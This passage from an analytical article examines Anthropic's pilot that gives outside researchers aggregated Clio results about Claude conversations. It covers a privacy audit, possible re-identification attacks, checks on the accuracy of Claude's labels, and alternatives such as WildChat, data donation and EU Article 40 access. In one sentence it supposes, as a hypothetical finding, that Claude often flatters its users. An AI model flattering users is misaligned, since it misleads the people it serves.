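The audit is reasonable evidence that a skilled stranger with public information and a modest budget would struggle to identify anyone from these files. That makes them much safer than the interview transcripts, which Li began matching to publications within a day of their release. Better models may find new ways to combine the clues in the clusters, but they cannot recover details that Clio left out of the descriptions and counts.

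The audit provides much less evidence about an attacker who knows the target personally, and none about planted conversations. It is also hard to judge how thorough the auditors were, because Anthropic does not say how many took part or which attacks they tried. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile. At that rate, $1,000 would pay for 250 to 1,000 searches, and the Stanford file alone has 891 clusters.

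An attack that uses only the counts, not the descriptions, would be worth trying. Shao and colleagues received tables that cross every pair of their 17 questions, 136 pairs in all. The US Census Bureau rebuilt individual records from overlapping tables of this kind. Clio withholds small counts, and most of the answers, such as how polite the user was, would not help find a person. But one question was about the user's country, and a rare task in a small country could considerably reduce the number of people the user might be.

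A failed attack would also be more informative if Anthropic included people the auditors might be able to find. Volunteers could hold distinctive conversations during the sampling period, and the auditors would receive facts that each volunteer's colleagues might know. If the auditors still found nobody, Anthropic would have evidence about attackers with this kind of knowledge, whom its threat model leaves out.

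Anthropic updated its threat model after Imperial's audit, so the published version differs slightly from the one Imperial tested. The passage excluding the identification of coding tools mentions the auditors' discovery, so Anthropic must have written at least part of that passage after the audit. The discovery may have been outside the original model too, since it exposed no person or organisation, but readers can't check this without the original.

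### Could anyone check the answers?

The Stanford study found a pattern that a survey would probably have missed. Shao and colleagues had Claude rate how much could go wrong with each task and how the user treated Claude's output. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least serious tasks and 13% of those about the most serious. But they also substantially reworked it less often in the most serious group (52% of conversations) than in the second most serious (60%). In the most serious group, they more often asked Claude to explain. The researchers worry that human oversight may weaken where mistakes would do the most harm. People may also have edited the output after leaving the chat, which Clio's data would not show.

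This finding depends on the accuracy of Claude's labels, which the researchers could not check against real Claude conversations. They tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, the model agreed with human labels 56% of the time, so the researchers rewrote the questions until it agreed on all ten. They had used these same conversations to improve the questions, and even a perfect score on ten new ones would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 70%. A later trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether the answers varied enough to be useful, not whether they were correct.

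The wording of the questions also matters for the study's best-known result. Anthropic announced that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. The study's figure is 56%, but it excludes the 34% of conversations that didn't involve a task with clear stakes, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. "Consequential" also covers more than readers may expect, since one of the examples in Claude's instructions is an email to a client that needs careful wording.

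Some badly worded questions worked in trial runs on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people use WildChat for more casual and creative purposes than they use Claude. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused Clio to write misleading descriptions. Anthropic's own researchers fix such problems by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

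Anthropic wrote guidance for the groups on mistakes Clio tends to make. If a question asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using such clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends multiple-choice questions instead, with an option for conversations in which nothing notable happened.

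This is good advice, but it makes it hard for outside critics to defend their findings. If a study finds that Claude often flatters its users, Anthropic can reply that Clio exaggerates, and the researchers cannot read the conversations to check. Anthropic can't easily prove that a favourable finding is accurate either, although its staff could in principle check a sample, as they did for topics in 2024.

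METR could at least compare some of Claude's answers with outside evidence. It checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take against the times developers had needed in an earlier study, and the two were correlated. METR had the transcripts for a previous project, so it could run simple checks that were impossible in the pilot. For example, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a spot check of 100 messages to confirm that a person, and not the software, had typed them.

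Anthropic also chose the partners, ran the queries, paid for the runs and decided which results to release. There is no sign that it steered the studies towards flattering findings, and it says it didn't. But since it picked groups it already trusted, the pilot could not test how it would treat a hostile critic's proposal. It has since invited other researchers to suggest studies. The company found the pilot slow and expensive, so it will probably have to turn many of them down. Its reasons for doing so will matter as much as the terms of its contracts.

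### Other ways to study conversations

Researchers have at least three alternatives to a programme run by the developer. Each one divides the risk and the control differently:

| Source of data | Who bears the privacy risk | Who controls the questions | Can researchers read the conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Users in the sample | Researchers, subject to Anthropic's review | No |
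| Public collections such as WildChat | People who agreed to publication, and anyone they mention | Anyone who downloads the data | Yes |
| Histories donated by users | Donors, and anyone they mention | The research team | Yes |
| Legal access under Article 40 | Users, whether or not they agree | Researchers, within limits set by law and a regulator | Only if the regulator's terms allow it |

The pilot posed a small risk to each user, but users had little say in taking part. Anthropic tells users in general terms that it may share grouped insights with outside audiences. It did not ask each person in the Claude.ai samples whether they wanted to be included in these studies.

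WildChat's creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Anyone can now read those conversations, so a critic can repeat a study or correct its labels without asking a company. The people who agreed face a lasting risk of being identified, and most agreed before AI agents could search the web for the author of a text. Researchers also cannot learn from the collection how people use products that WildChat never offered, such as Claude Code.

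Data donation gives people more choice. A user downloads her own chat history and sends some or all of it to a research team, ideally after deleting anything she wants to keep private. The developer does not control the research questions, and if a university runs the study, an ethics committee will often review it. The team can also ask donors about their lives outside the chatbot, which makes the data more useful but also more identifying. The donor depends on the team to store everything securely, and the people she mentions have not agreed to share their information.

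Donors are also unlikely to be typical users. The invented vet might donate the conversations about her talks and withhold the one about levodopa, so a study of donated histories would probably underestimate how often people ask about serious illness. Donation may be more useful for checking a system like Clio. If a few hundred Claude users donated conversations, researchers could read them and correct badly worded questions before Anthropic ran them on a representative sample. This would be a better trial than using WildChat, because the conversations would come from Claude.

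The third alternative is access required by law, which does not depend on the goodwill of a company or its users. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give data to vetted researchers. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The new obligations will apply from January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

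A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the researcher meets the legal conditions, the coordinator sends the company a request on the researcher's behalf, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The researcher must show that the data is necessary and proportionate for the project, and may use it only for that project. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, the coordinator also decides how the researcher gets access, and could, for example, require work to be done in a secure research centre.

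This stops the company from choosing the researchers, but the law limits what they can study. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* says researchers can get access only to study "systemic risks" or efforts to reduce them, and that scholars are still debating what the term covers. A study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers' mental health would probably qualify, but Stanford's questions about how people rework an AI model's output might not.

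It is also unclear whether researchers will be able to request ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The Commission based its designation on ChatGPT's search function, which many conversations never use. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided. The designation does not cover Claude.

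There is little experience to draw on, even for older services. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* reports that regulators and companies met to prepare for the first requests from vetted researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

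Chatbot conversations would be a harder test, because people tell chatbots things they would never post on a platform. If a coordinator let researchers read whole conversations, it would expose users to more risk than Anthropic's pilot did, and without their consent. If it gave researchers only grouped results, they would again be unable to check the model's labels. A coordinator could instead let a few researchers read a small random sample under supervision, measure how often the labels were wrong, and publish the error rates alongside results from the full dataset.
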